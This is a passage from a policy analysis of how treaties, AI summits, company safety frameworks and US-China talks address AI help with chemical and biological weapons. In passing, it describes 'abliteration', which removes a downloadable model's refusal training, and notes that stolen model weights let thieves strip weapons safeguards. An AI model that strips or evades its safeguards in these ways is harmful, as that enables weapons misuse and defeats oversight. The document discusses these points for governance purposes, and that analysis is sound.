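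In export control, AI can help a company work out whether its product needs a license and whether the buyer looks suspicious. It could also find contradictions in a country's annual BWC declaration before the government submits it. Nobody had yet used AI for BWC reporting when Smith and colleagues wrote, but reporting may be the most useful place to start, since many members do not report regularly and small governments have few people to do the work.

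Smith and colleagues were more cautious about using AI to detect secret weapons programs or verify compliance, as the United States has proposed. They described such ideas as largely untested and in some cases politically contentious. In *How the Biological Weapons Convention could verify treaty compliance*, Revill (2024), who leads UNIDIR's work on WMD, pointed out that investigators may now have methods that negotiators lacked in the 1990s, such as using public data and tracing the origin of microbes. But a gap remains between what is technically possible and what governments will accept. An AI system that flagged a foreign laboratory would only raise a suspicion, because the BWC gives nobody the right to inspect it.

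Smith and colleagues recommended that BWC members set up a regular forum to discuss these tools, agree on ways to make digital records trustworthy and keep people accountable for decisions. They also wanted members to treat digital capacity as part of the peaceful cooperation that Article X promises. This is both fair and politically sensible, because many developing countries judge the BWC by what it does for their own science and are unlikely to welcome monitoring tools that only rich countries can run.

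### How AI reached the BWC working group

AI has come up in the working group's sessions mainly in discussions of the proposed mechanism for reviewing science and technology, which specialists have also tested in a simulation. At the August 2026 session, where the chair warned about AI-designed viruses, delegates made progress on the mechanism's reporting schedule, according to NTI. They discussed annual reports to member states and periodic compilations for review conferences.

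A yearly report would be a large improvement on the present arrangement, but the leading companies release new models every few months, so the mechanism would also need a way to issue warnings between reports.

Delegates still disagreed sharply about transfer controls. Some governments want easier access to biological materials, technology and expertise for peaceful purposes, while others insist on their right to refuse transfers that could contribute to weapons. The dispute also affects AI, because export controls can cover software and technical knowledge. Delegations may disagree, for example, about whether an AI tool for designing proteins is help they are owed under Article X or something to restrict.

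Guterres addressed the group by video on 7 December 2026, at the start of its last planned session. He warned that AI and other new tools were making biology's destructive power "more accessible, and faster to unleash than ever before", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. He urged delegates to agree on their report that week, in time for the 2027 review conference, and asked governments to give the new mechanisms enough people and money.

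Two weeks earlier in Bridgetown, Guterres had called for a separate framework on AI risk, so he evidently sees the two approaches as compatible. In Geneva he connected AI to biological weapons far more directly than in the reported Bridgetown proposal. But in his reported remarks he did not ask anything of AI developers or propose a role for the BWC in testing their models.

### Private companies and the need for consensus

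Critics of this approach point out that both conventions bind only states, so treaty bodies would have no power over the companies that build AI, even if they understood the technology perfectly.

The CWC suggests how a treaty could partly govern private AI developers. OPCW inspectors visit private chemical plants because governments accepted that duty and passed laws to carry it out. BWC members could likewise treat rules for AI developers as part of the "necessary measures" that Article IV already requires, without amending the treaty or waiting for other governments to act. However, most leading developers are in the United States and China, so laws in those two countries would matter more than laws in the other 188.

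Inspecting a model would also be harder than inspecting a plant. An inspector can take a sample from a reactor and send it to a laboratory. Test results for a model depend on how the tester prompts it and which safeguards are switched on, and the company may replace the model before the inspector's report is ready. The OPCW would need experienced model testers as well as the data scientists its working group wants it to hire.

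Treaty bodies have limited contact with AI developers. The OPCW's group had a member from Google DeepMind and heard from speakers at DeepMind, IBM and the chipmaker NVIDIA. But nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic or the British and American AI institutes was among its members or listed speakers, and a company that lends an expert has no duty to share its test results. The BWC has even less contact with developers. Several people have proposed formal links between model testers and the treaty bodies, but none of the programs described here depends on such a link.

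Deadlock is a much greater problem for the BWC, which decides by consensus, than for the OPCW, whose Director-General could set up the AI group without a vote by member states. Under its mandate, the BWC's working group has only 15 days of meetings a year and was urged to finish before the end of 2025 if possible (BWC Working Group, *Draft final report of the Working Group*, 2025).

An unrelated dispute can block a scientific mechanism that most members want. At the 2022 review conference, members could not agree on the usual article-by-article review of the treaty because of allegations that some states were doing weapons-related research.

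Defenders of the treaties reply that a new global body would contain the same governments and have the same disputes. This is a fair answer to those who want a new treaty, but it is less convincing against model testing by companies and institutes, which can go ahead without the agreement of 190 states. UNIDIR can also keep holding briefings whatever the working group decides, though briefings cannot replace a body that assesses new models and reports to every member.

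Even if delegates agree on their text by 11 December, the review conference will still have to adopt it in 2027. Members would then have to choose the experts, pay for them and decide what information to request from AI companies, which will have released many more models by then.

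## The case for summits, voluntary commitments and model testing

AI companies will release many models before BWC members can set up a body to assess them. Developers can already examine their models closely before release, and so can the British and American AI institutes when a developer agrees. Supporters of summits and voluntary commitments therefore want willing governments and companies to test models now, agree on which capabilities are too dangerous to release without safeguards, and share their findings. Other countries could join later.

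Summits have been quick. Six months after the first one, at Bletchley Park, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union met in Seoul and agreed on a description of AI-assisted weapons misuse. The BWC's working group, by contrast, has been negotiating since 2023. The comparison is a little unfair to the BWC, because governments find it much easier to agree on a non-binding declaration.

### Chemical and biological weapons in the summit texts

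Most of the record consists of six texts: four summit declarations, a set of promises that companies made in Seoul, and the Paris Call of November 2026, which came from a separate meeting that President Macron hosted.

| Text | Signatories | Notable absentees | Closest wording on weapons | BWC, CWC or Resolution 1540 named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | Russia | "cybersecurity and biotechnology" | No |
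| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | China, Brazil, Russia | "chemical or biological weapons, as well as their means of delivery" | All three |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | DeepSeek, Alibaba | "severe risks" | No, only "relevant international agreements" |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Nearly 60 countries, plus other bodies | United States, United Kingdom | None | No |
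| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 88 countries and organizations, later 91 | No leading AI power | None | No |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | 6 countries and 10 companies at first | United States, China, Google, Meta | "the cyber and CBRN domains" | No |

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), governments wrote that they were "especially concerned" about frontier AI in fields such as cybersecurity and biotechnology, but they did not mention weapons. They promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop policies at home and support a research network. They also promised several times to work through "existing international fora", which could include the weapons treaty bodies, but they did not name any.

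The *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (AI Seoul Summit, 2024) went much further. In it, ministers recognized that a model could pose severe risks if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. They also affirmed the importance of acting consistently with the CWC, the BWC and Security Council Resolution 1540. None of the other five texts mentions any of these three instruments or uses the word "weapons".

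The Seoul wording closely resembles Resolution 1540, which also concerns non-state actors and means of delivery. Unlike the resolution, the Seoul wording omits nuclear weapons. It also omits governments that might use AI in a secret program, although the BWC and CWC were written mainly with governments in mind. The reference to the treaties created no new duty and gave no task to the OPCW or the BWC. The ministers asked each state only to act in accordance with its own obligations, and Israel, which signed the Seoul text, has ratified neither convention.

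The more ambitious promise concerned thresholds, the levels of capability at which a model would pose a severe risk without added protections. Governments planned to work with companies and researchers on proposals for these before the next summit, in France. It was the first time governments had agreed to develop shared thresholds for frontier AI, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. China took part in the discussions but did not sign.

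A day earlier, sixteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese firm Zhipu, agreed to publish a safety framework before the French summit. Each would set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain how it would stay below them. In the extreme case, a company would not develop or deploy a model.

In AGORA's text of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies did not mention any weapon, but they agreed that thresholds should "align with relevant international agreements to which their home governments are party". The United States, China, France and South Korea all belong to the BWC and the CWC, so a developer in any of those countries arguably promised to take both treaties into account. That clause is the only place in the six texts where companies accepted any connection to the treaties, and it does not name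 them.

### Why the subject faded and returned

The Paris summit in February 2025 dropped the subject of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Its *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (AI Action Summit, 2025) covers access to AI, jobs, energy and the environment. In the short paragraph on safety, the signatories noted the earlier voluntary commitments and promised to keep addressing risks to "information integrity". The statement sets no thresholds and does not mention the work on them that ministers had promised in Seoul.

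A note at the top limits the statement to civil uses of AI, as at previous summits. The Seoul ministers discussed misuse by non-state actors under the same limit, so it does not explain why the statement omits weapons.

The host's priorities explain more. Macron used the summit to announce €109 billion of private investment in French AI. The organizers left so little room for work on security threats and company safety frameworks that participants presented it in nearby hotels, according to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* from RUSI, a London defense institute. ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement* reported that Britain refused to sign partly because the statement did not address national security, and that US Vice President JD Vance warned against over-regulation. China, which had held back in Seoul, signed in Paris, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a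 study of British AI policy.

The New Delhi summit a year later brought the United States, Britain and China back together with a declaration that asked even less of them. The full text, reprinted in *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026), uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses the word "risk". Its section on security recognizes "industry-led voluntary measures" and a shared collection of technical tools. India wanted to spread AI's benefits to countries that had little of the technology, and many participants hoped to loosen the hold of a few American and Chinese companies, according to Fortune's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The risk that AI could help someone build a weapon did not fit well with that agenda. Endorsements later rose to 91, according to Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*.

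Wider membership probably also made the texts vaguer, but it cannot be the whole reason. The Bletchley declaration singled out biotechnology even though it had more signatories than Seoul's, including both the United States and China. The biggest changes between 2024 and 2025 were in what the hosts wanted from the meeting and what the new American administration would accept.

Then in November 2026 Macron, who had hosted the summit where the subject disappeared, brought it back with the Paris Call, which refers to preventing misuse "in the cyber and CBRN domains" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). He spoke of "real risks to our collective security" (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Events had probably helped to change minds. The declaration cites the Security Council's September meeting on AI and the Norwegian and Finnish call for control of frontier models.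 By then Anthropic and OpenAI had for more than a year been treating some of their own models as potentially useful to a beginner seeking a biological weapon.

### What the Paris Call adds

Most of the Paris Call is about testing. Governments, researchers and developers promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and methods. They agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to build a public repository, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

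For weapons, the limit to "non-sensitive" information excludes a lot, because developers and institutes already withhold the details that BWC delegates would most like to see. The standard format might still be valuable if it included a plain overall judgment, such as whether a model had crossed a company's biological threshold, and named who had checked.

The promises on incidents are also less specific about weapons than about other dangers. The signatories recognized the value of sharing timely information on "serious cyber and AI control incidents" and on other early signs of serious harm. A user's repeated attempts to get help with a pathogen would at best count as one of those other signs, so a company would have to decide whether to report them.

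Developers promised to support testing by independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and qualified the promise again in the same sentence with "as appropriate". They also promised to be able to shut down models within their control. For models that anyone can download, they only acknowledged the danger of "abliteration", in which someone removes the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

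The list of signatories changed quickly. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, along with ten companies and four civil society groups, and was open to new endorsements. The Dutch government's version, published a day later, added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omitted the Japanese company Sakana AI.

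The wording also differs in one place, where the Canadian text describes agreement on the urgency of "transparency, incident reporting and risk management" and the version in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) adds "verification". But the Paris Call does not provide for anything like the OPCW's inspections.

### Which companies set weapons thresholds

Four more companies joined the Seoul commitments after the summit, making 20. By December 2025, twelve had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. Eleven of the twelve cover chemical or biological misuse in some form. The exception is the Canadian firm Cohere, which focused on issues such as malware and discrimination.

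Nine frameworks contain capability thresholds, all of which address biological weapons, chemical weapons or both. The frameworks come from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, the coding company Magic and the Emirati company G42. Magic and G42 cover only biological threats. The South Korean company Naver and the chipmaker NVIDIA list weapons among the risks but set no capability threshold.

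Ten months after the deadline, the other eight signatories had still not met it. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi as having published no framework. IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also noted that none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework. Mistral later signed the Paris Call.

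Even the published frameworks often fall short of the strongest promise companies made at Seoul, which was not to "develop or deploy" a model whose risks they cannot contain. METR found that nine frameworks include conditions for halting deployment and eight include conditions for halting development, but only six include both. Those six belong to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft, which make up fewer than a third of the 20 signatories.

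The commitments changed what companies write about weapons. Only three companies had well-known frameworks before the Seoul summit, and now each leading developer has publicly stated, in some cases in quite some detail, what it would regard as dangerous. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) noted that frameworks focused mainly on CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous behavior. Diplomats have nothing comparable from the companies that sell laboratory equipment or synthetic DNA.

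### Attempts at a common threshold

The leading companies define the lower danger level in similar terms. Anthropic's threshold is significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds. OpenAI's is meaningful help to "novice" actors in creating known threats, and Google DeepMind's is help that lets "low to medium resourced actors" cause additional harm on a severe scale.

The companies differ in how they measure the help a model would give an attacker. OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind's is a world without generative AI. Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, which could make the threshold harder to reach whenever a competitor's model offers the same help.

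Companies have also reached different conclusions about their models. In May 2025, Anthropic provisionally treated Claude Opus 4 as having crossed its lower threshold, and OpenAI took the same precaution with GPT-5 that year without definitive evidence. In November 2025, Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its threshold. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the models differed or only the standards used to judge them.

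Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to derive a common minimum from this wording. They started from expected harm:

expected harm = *N* × *P* × *H*

Here *N* is the number of attempts per year, *P* is the chance that an attempt succeeds and *H* is the harm from a success. The model's contribution is the expected harm with the model minus the expected harm without it. In an invented example, 20 attempts a year, each with a 1 per cent chance of causing 500 casualties, give 100 expected casualties a year. If a model doubled the chance to 2 per cent, it would add another 100.

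They then adjusted for how the company releases the model. A public online service counts as 1, a service limited to vetted customers counts as less than 1, and a downloadable model can count as more than 1 because users can remove its safeguards. If vetting customers cut exposure to a tenth, the added harm in the example would fall to 10. The same model could therefore be acceptable under one kind of release but not another, and few companies make this explicit in their thresholds.

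Anterola and colleagues could fill in illustrative values for cyberattacks but not for biology, where the evidence was too thin to support a number. An attack's chance of success depends on every stage, but most tests measure the stages where information is the main obstacle, not those where practical skill matters. They therefore don't show how much AI helps with the whole task. Without better evidence on that, nobody can set the kind of biological threshold that ministers in Seoul wanted by early 2025.

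Companies are also uncertain about the wording of their own thresholds. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that it was hard to be confident whether a model passed its lower threshold. It added that "many models already" gave significant help on a very literal reading of the upper threshold, and that it would probably revise the text. This is candid, but a published threshold therefore gives outsiders only a rough idea of what will trigger stronger protections.

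### What the institutes have tested

Government institutes are supposed to check what companies report. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, including for biological capabilities. Supporters of this approach see those tests as the example to follow, because government specialists, some with access to classified knowledge of weapons, examined the systems while the developers could still change them.

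The international network of institutes has worked on less sensitive matters. In its first three joint exercises, in 2024 and 2025, members mostly tested how models perform in different languages and how AI agents handle fraud, private information and cyberattacks. None of the exercises focused on chemical or biological weapons. Members have since renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety".

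The choice of subjects makes sense, because members can openly compare answers in different languages, while not all of them have the cleared staff and secure computers needed for a biological weapons test. The exercises have at least taught members to run the same test and get comparable results. In Seoul, governments planned to share evaluation datasets "as appropriate", and the Paris Call gives the network a role in making methods and results more comparable. Neither the Seoul text nor the Paris Call commits any government to share weapons-related results with the network, let alone with the treaty bodies.

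A few governments work in both disarmament diplomacy and AI governance. Five months after the Seoul summit, South Korea's representative told the OPCW's Executive Council that advances such as AI could contribute to a re-emergence of chemical weapons use, and welcomed the council's decision to take up emerging technologies (Ahn, 2024). However, the representative was raising a diplomatic concern, not presenting an institute's test results.

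### Enforcement, membership and self-assessment

No company has faced a formal penalty for breaking the Seoul commitments, because they do not provide for one. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Paris Call also has no means of enforcement, and it contains neither common risk limits nor deadlines. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cited research that found companies had kept earlier voluntary promises unevenly. They did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. This weakness is worrying because a thief who copies the weights can remove the safeguards against weapons misuse.

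Supporters can answer that voluntary commitments can become the basis for law. California now requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and the European Union's code of practice calls for measurable risk levels. Legislators could write such rules more easily because companies had already shown what a framework looks like. This is a good defense of starting with voluntary commitments, but it depends on a body with legal power later making them binding. So far, national or regional governments have done this, rather than summits.

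A small group is a strength if it includes the right members. A commitment by the ten most capable developers would cover nearly all new dangerous capabilities when they first appear, and the other 180 countries would benefit without signing. But the Paris Call lacks some of the members it needs. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussions, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did sign, which shows that American companies can join without their government, though they could also leave without its permission.

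Partial membership also weakens the commitments of the companies that do join. Google DeepMind has acknowledged that its framework will reduce risk for society only if all relevant organizations provide similar protection. OpenAI considers "marginal risk", the danger its model adds to what is already available. If a less careful competitor releases a model that helps with weapons, the next model adds less marginal risk, and its developer has less reason to restrict it. Anterola and colleagues warned that such pressures could lead to a race to the bottom.

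The hardest objection to answer is that companies judge themselves by rules they can rewrite. Anthropic's framework in force in December 2025 covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and its upper threshold referred to "moderately resourced state programs". By April 2026 the thresholds covered only chemical and biological weapons, and the upper one gave an expert-backed team as its example. Anthropic may have had good reasons for the change, but no outside body had to approve it.

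In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve frameworks against 65 criteria and gave them low scores. They acknowledged that a young field might be expected to score badly compared with aviation or nuclear power. They also found many commitments too vague for outsiders to tell whether the company had kept them. SaferAI, the group that did the grading, still endorsed the Paris Call, presumably because it thought a weak commitment to outside testing was better than none.

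The companies' record on weapons is better than this criticism might suggest. Anthropic and OpenAI both applied extra protections when they could not rule out that a model had become dangerous, although waiting for proof would have been cheaper. They may not keep doing so, particularly if a competitor stops. Independent testers with guaranteed access could make these precautions easier to trust, but under the Paris Call, testers get access only if developers agree.

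### The next summit

Switzerland is due to host the next AI summit in Geneva in 2027, the same year BWC members hold their review conference there. Organizers could easily invite the BWC's support unit or the OPCW's scientific advisers. They could also reuse the Seoul statement's language on weapons, which 27 governments have already accepted. That would require China to accept the language for the first time and the United States to agree to it again.

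Britain also wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). The G20 includes the United States, China, Russia, India and Brazil, so it would bring in several of the governments missing from the Paris Call. But a text acceptable to all of them may leave out the weapons, as happened in New Delhi.

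## The case for national control and direct deals between major powers

A government can stop a company under its authority from releasing a dangerous model, which an international text could not do even if every G20 member accepted it. The government can require tests before release, send in inspectors, prosecute executives and restrict the sale of advanced chips. Supporters of national control therefore expect more from domestic action by the United States and China, and from deals between the two, than from any declaration by 193 governments.

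Small groups can also act faster and keep secrets more easily. The nuclear powers employ people with classified knowledge of weapons, who can judge a model's answers without sharing the questions. The Stimson Center observed that many of the UN's procedures date from an era of telegrams. Even the BWC began largely as a deal between two rivals. In August 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts to the disarmament conference in Geneva, and the convention opened for signature the following April.

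Supporters also fear that central control would hold back useful technology. A worldwide rule strict enough to stop a model from helping with any dangerous pathogen might also stop it from helping with a vaccine, and the mistake would be hard to correct if every government had to agree to the change.

### How the American, Russian and independent arguments differ

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, presented the American position to the UN Security Council in September 2026, saying that worries about controlling AI were no reason to pause its development "or to constrain it with new global governance structure" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). He also said the United States wanted its "allies and partners" to share in the technology's benefits, in effect offering them access to American AI without a say in its rules.

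In September 2025, Kratsios told the Council that the UN would not dictate American AI policy, according to the Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*. In New Delhi in February 2026, he said AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control" (AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026)).

This position would be stronger if Washington controlled its own developers more tightly. In May 2026 the administration was considering a mandatory government review of new models before release, Tech Policy Press reported. But in September Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The administration has been firmer on chips, further restricting Chinese companies' access to advanced ones in November. Those restrictions may slow Chinese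 developers, but they don't limit what a terrorist can learn from an existing model.

Russia also wants control to stay with national governments, but for different reasons. The United States has a lead to protect, while Russia has no leading developer and mainly wants to prevent others from making rules for it. Its diplomats insist that each state should decide how to control AI under its own jurisdiction, and that any international rules need consensus among governments. Consensus would give Russia the same power to block a text that the United States has. Russia is less hostile to universal treaties than the United States is, and has long called for a legally binding BWC protocol.

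Independent sceptics worry more about cheating. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* advises talking to China but signing nothing. Its main example is the naval treaty that the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed after the First World War to limit their battleships. By the time Japan withdrew in 1934 and began building freely, the others had already shaped their navies around the limits. The BWC's history supports the same worry, because the Soviet Union helped write the convention and then ran a huge secret weapons program in violation of it.

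The naval comparison is less convincing for terrorism. A country that stops its chatbots from helping terrorists loses very little even if its rival cheats, because it isn't giving up military power as it would with battleships. Analysts at CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, acknowledged China's poor record on earlier promises, including a 2015 deal on cybersecurity. They still favored talks because talks might keep AI from setting off a crisis.

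### What Lewis thinks an agreement would need

Before the United States and China set up their current AI dialogue, James Lewis made a more detailed case in an essay for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) in Washington. He began with the need for a shared sense of danger, which American and Soviet leaders had from the Cuban Missile Crisis and their memories of the Second World War. AI has not yet produced a comparable shock.

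Governments must then agree that they need to act, and Lewis saw little sign of this. China had expressed concern about weaponized AI but seemed to believe it could manage the risk without pausing development, and Russia's thinking was unclear. He did not think American export controls could replace an agreement, and technical safeguards would also need every party's political consent.

Lewis wanted few participants, because each additional country makes agreement harder. He ruled out the UN as a place to start, and warned that giving private organizations an equal seat could turn "negotiations into seminars". But an agreement without China would have limited value, and he expected Russia, Europe and perhaps India to want a place too. He also suspected that China might negotiate mainly to slow the United States down. He wrote that in talks on conventional weapons, China had always proposed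 thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own.

Lewis considered two forms an agreement could take. The presidents of the United States, China and Russia could promise not to use AI to develop advanced biological weapons, but he thought this unlikely while China and Russia were preoccupied and the Trump administration preferred to focus on trade. Alternatively, negotiators could set performance thresholds like those of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of countries that restrict missile exports. Its strictest controls apply to missiles that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometers. Lewis argued that nobody understands AI well enough to write lasting thresholds for it. Anterola and colleagues had the same difficulty when they tried to quantify biological risk.

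Controls on biology can also easily go too far. Lewis recalled that people working against biological weapons had earlier considered restricting breweries, because brewing equipment can also produce them.

He concluded that calls for an international AI agreement were premature, and that governments would do better for now to amend existing non-proliferation agreements. His view is close to that of the treaties' defenders, though they would give people and money priority over new wording.

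Amending the BWC also fits badly with Lewis's preference for small groups, because supporters of any change would have to persuade 190 members one by one. The events of 1971 suggest that the main powers could get around this by first agreeing on a text among themselves and then bringing it to everyone else.

Lewis was also less alarmed than many AI specialists about biological weapons themselves. He considered them easy to make but unpredictable and hard to use, and he mentioned only two cases of use, one in a salad bar and one in a subway car. He left out Japan's attacks on Chinese cities during the Second World War and the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. Fear of infecting their own side should also restrain governments more than terrorists who are willing to die.

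### The US–China dialogue and alert channel

China has since proved more willing to talk than Lewis expected. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to hold a new dialogue. The two governments had held a first round of official AI talks in Geneva in 2024. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the results as modest, apart from an understanding between Presidents Biden and Xi in November 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons.

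Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks left out chip export controls. Later that week Xi Jinping visited Washington, and each government published its own account of what the two leaders had agreed.

The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes the text and notes that "super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI. The White House said both sides had agreed to use the term. The Chinese version, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), contains the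 same two promises but still uses the term "artificial intelligence".

The gaps in the announcements matter more than the name. By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents they would report or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Suppose an American company discovered that a user in a third country had spent weeks trying to get its model's help with a pathogen. Washington could treat this as a serious AI incident or as an ordinary police matter, and Beijing would have no grounds for complaint if it was not told.

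Even a vague channel may be useful if officials get used to calling each other. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) urged the two governments to form that habit before they need it.

Several American analysts wanted AI talks between the US and China to cover weapons. Brookings proposed a short list of risks that included help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The Council on Foreign Relations pointed out that a biological attack by a non-state actor could be catastrophic for both countries, though it wanted Washington to combine safety talks with tighter export controls. Before the May summit, officials had considered misuse by non-state actors as a possible topic, according to Digital Watch's *US and China reportedly weigh AI risk talks ahead of leaders' summit*.

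Public accounts of the November agenda did not name biological misuse. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent expected the two sides to share methods for testing models. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to Chinese state media, listed a common definition of "major risk", rules for reporting incidents such as a model escaping control, and a voice for more countries. Biological weapons could fit under testing or "major risk", but only if negotiators chose to include them.

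Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but it is unclear whether a separate round of the dialogue took place that month. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still gave November as the date of the next dialogue. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). His reported remarks did not mention biological misuse. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work nine days after the meeting.

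The choice of negotiators may also affect the agenda. Bessent leads for the United States, and Liao Min, a Chinese vice finance minister, helped prepare the talks. Both men know trade and finance well, but neither ministry would normally lead policy on biological weapons. The two presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Trump's offer to verify the BWC with AI

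The United States has been more willing to use AI to enforce an existing treaty than to accept new rules for AI. On 23 September 2025, a day before Kratsios's first speech to the Security Council, Trump told the General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust".

This was a notable change, because the United States had rejected the draft BWC protocol in 2001. American officials argued then that inspections would not catch cheaters and could expose the secrets of companies and biodefense laboratories. Software that works from outside a laboratory might avoid some of those objections. For example, it could compare a country's annual declarations with its scientific publications, trade records and satellite images, and flag any mismatches.

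Trump did not explain how the system would work. At the First Committee that autumn, the American delegation invited other governments to join the project. It is unclear how many have accepted or how far the project has advanced since then.

Among specialists, Fluegel (2025) wrote in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* that the speech offered a chance worth taking. Smith and colleagues were more guarded in their SIPRI study.

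BWC diplomats have good reasons to share that caution. If an American agency built the system and chose its data, Russia or Iran would probably dismiss its findings. The system would also work best on countries that publish a lot and worst on closed ones, where a secret program is easiest to hide. The idea would be easier to accept if several governments built the system together and could examine its data and errors, but that would require the kind of multilateral negotiation this approach tries to avoid.

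### Countries and developers outside a two-power deal

Smaller states can speak in a UN debate even when they have no vote. Foreign Minister Vivian Balakrishnan of Singapore told the Security Council in a debate on AI that his country was "a tiny city state" and not a Council member, according to a United Nations transcript. In the same debate, the European Union called for international rules as ambitious as its own AI Act. Singapore has no such chance to speak in a dialogue between the United States and China. Even China may have trouble shaping the agenda of those talks. An analysis from Tsinghua CISS, a research center in Beijing, warned that the United States was supplying many of the proposed items.

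China does not want the two powers to settle everything alone. It is not opposed to international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), so it is pursuing both UN oversight and direct deals with the United States, which accepts only direct deals.

A bilateral deal would also not bind developers in other countries, such as Mistral in France, Naver in South Korea, Cohere in Canada and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. These developers may trail the American leaders, but as they and others caught up, a deal that covered nearly every dangerous model when it was signed would cover a smaller share each year.

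Supporters can reply that the two powers have influence well beyond their borders. The United States could make chip sales conditional on safety rules, and both countries could require anyone selling AI services in their markets to follow the same rules. This is a serious answer, since few developers could do without both American chips and those two markets. But these measures would still not control downloaded models, and other governments would resent enforcing rules they had no part in writing.

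Direct deals are also limited because Washington and Beijing have strong reasons to cooperate against terrorists but much less reason to let each other inspect their military laboratories. An agreement that covered only non-state actors would leave out secret government programs.

The two powers could reduce some of these problems by publishing their agreements. If they published a shared definition of "major risk" that included help with biological weapons, regulators in Paris, Seoul and Abu Dhabi could apply it to their own companies without waiting for a treaty.

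## How much AI adds to chemical and biological weapons risk

Regulators applying a shared definition of "major risk" would have to judge how much a given model helps someone make a weapon. The four views differ first on how much AI helps and on who can judge this. The case for new institutions is strong if AI lets beginners do what once took trained scientists. If it mainly saves time for people who already have skills and materials, governments might manage with the present treaties, provided the treaty bodies had more staff and better information.

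In studies from 2025 and 2026, AI models helped beginners a great deal with written and computer-based biology tasks. But in the largest laboratory trial, they did not significantly increase the number of beginners who finished the work.

### How the International AI Safety Report changed its judgment

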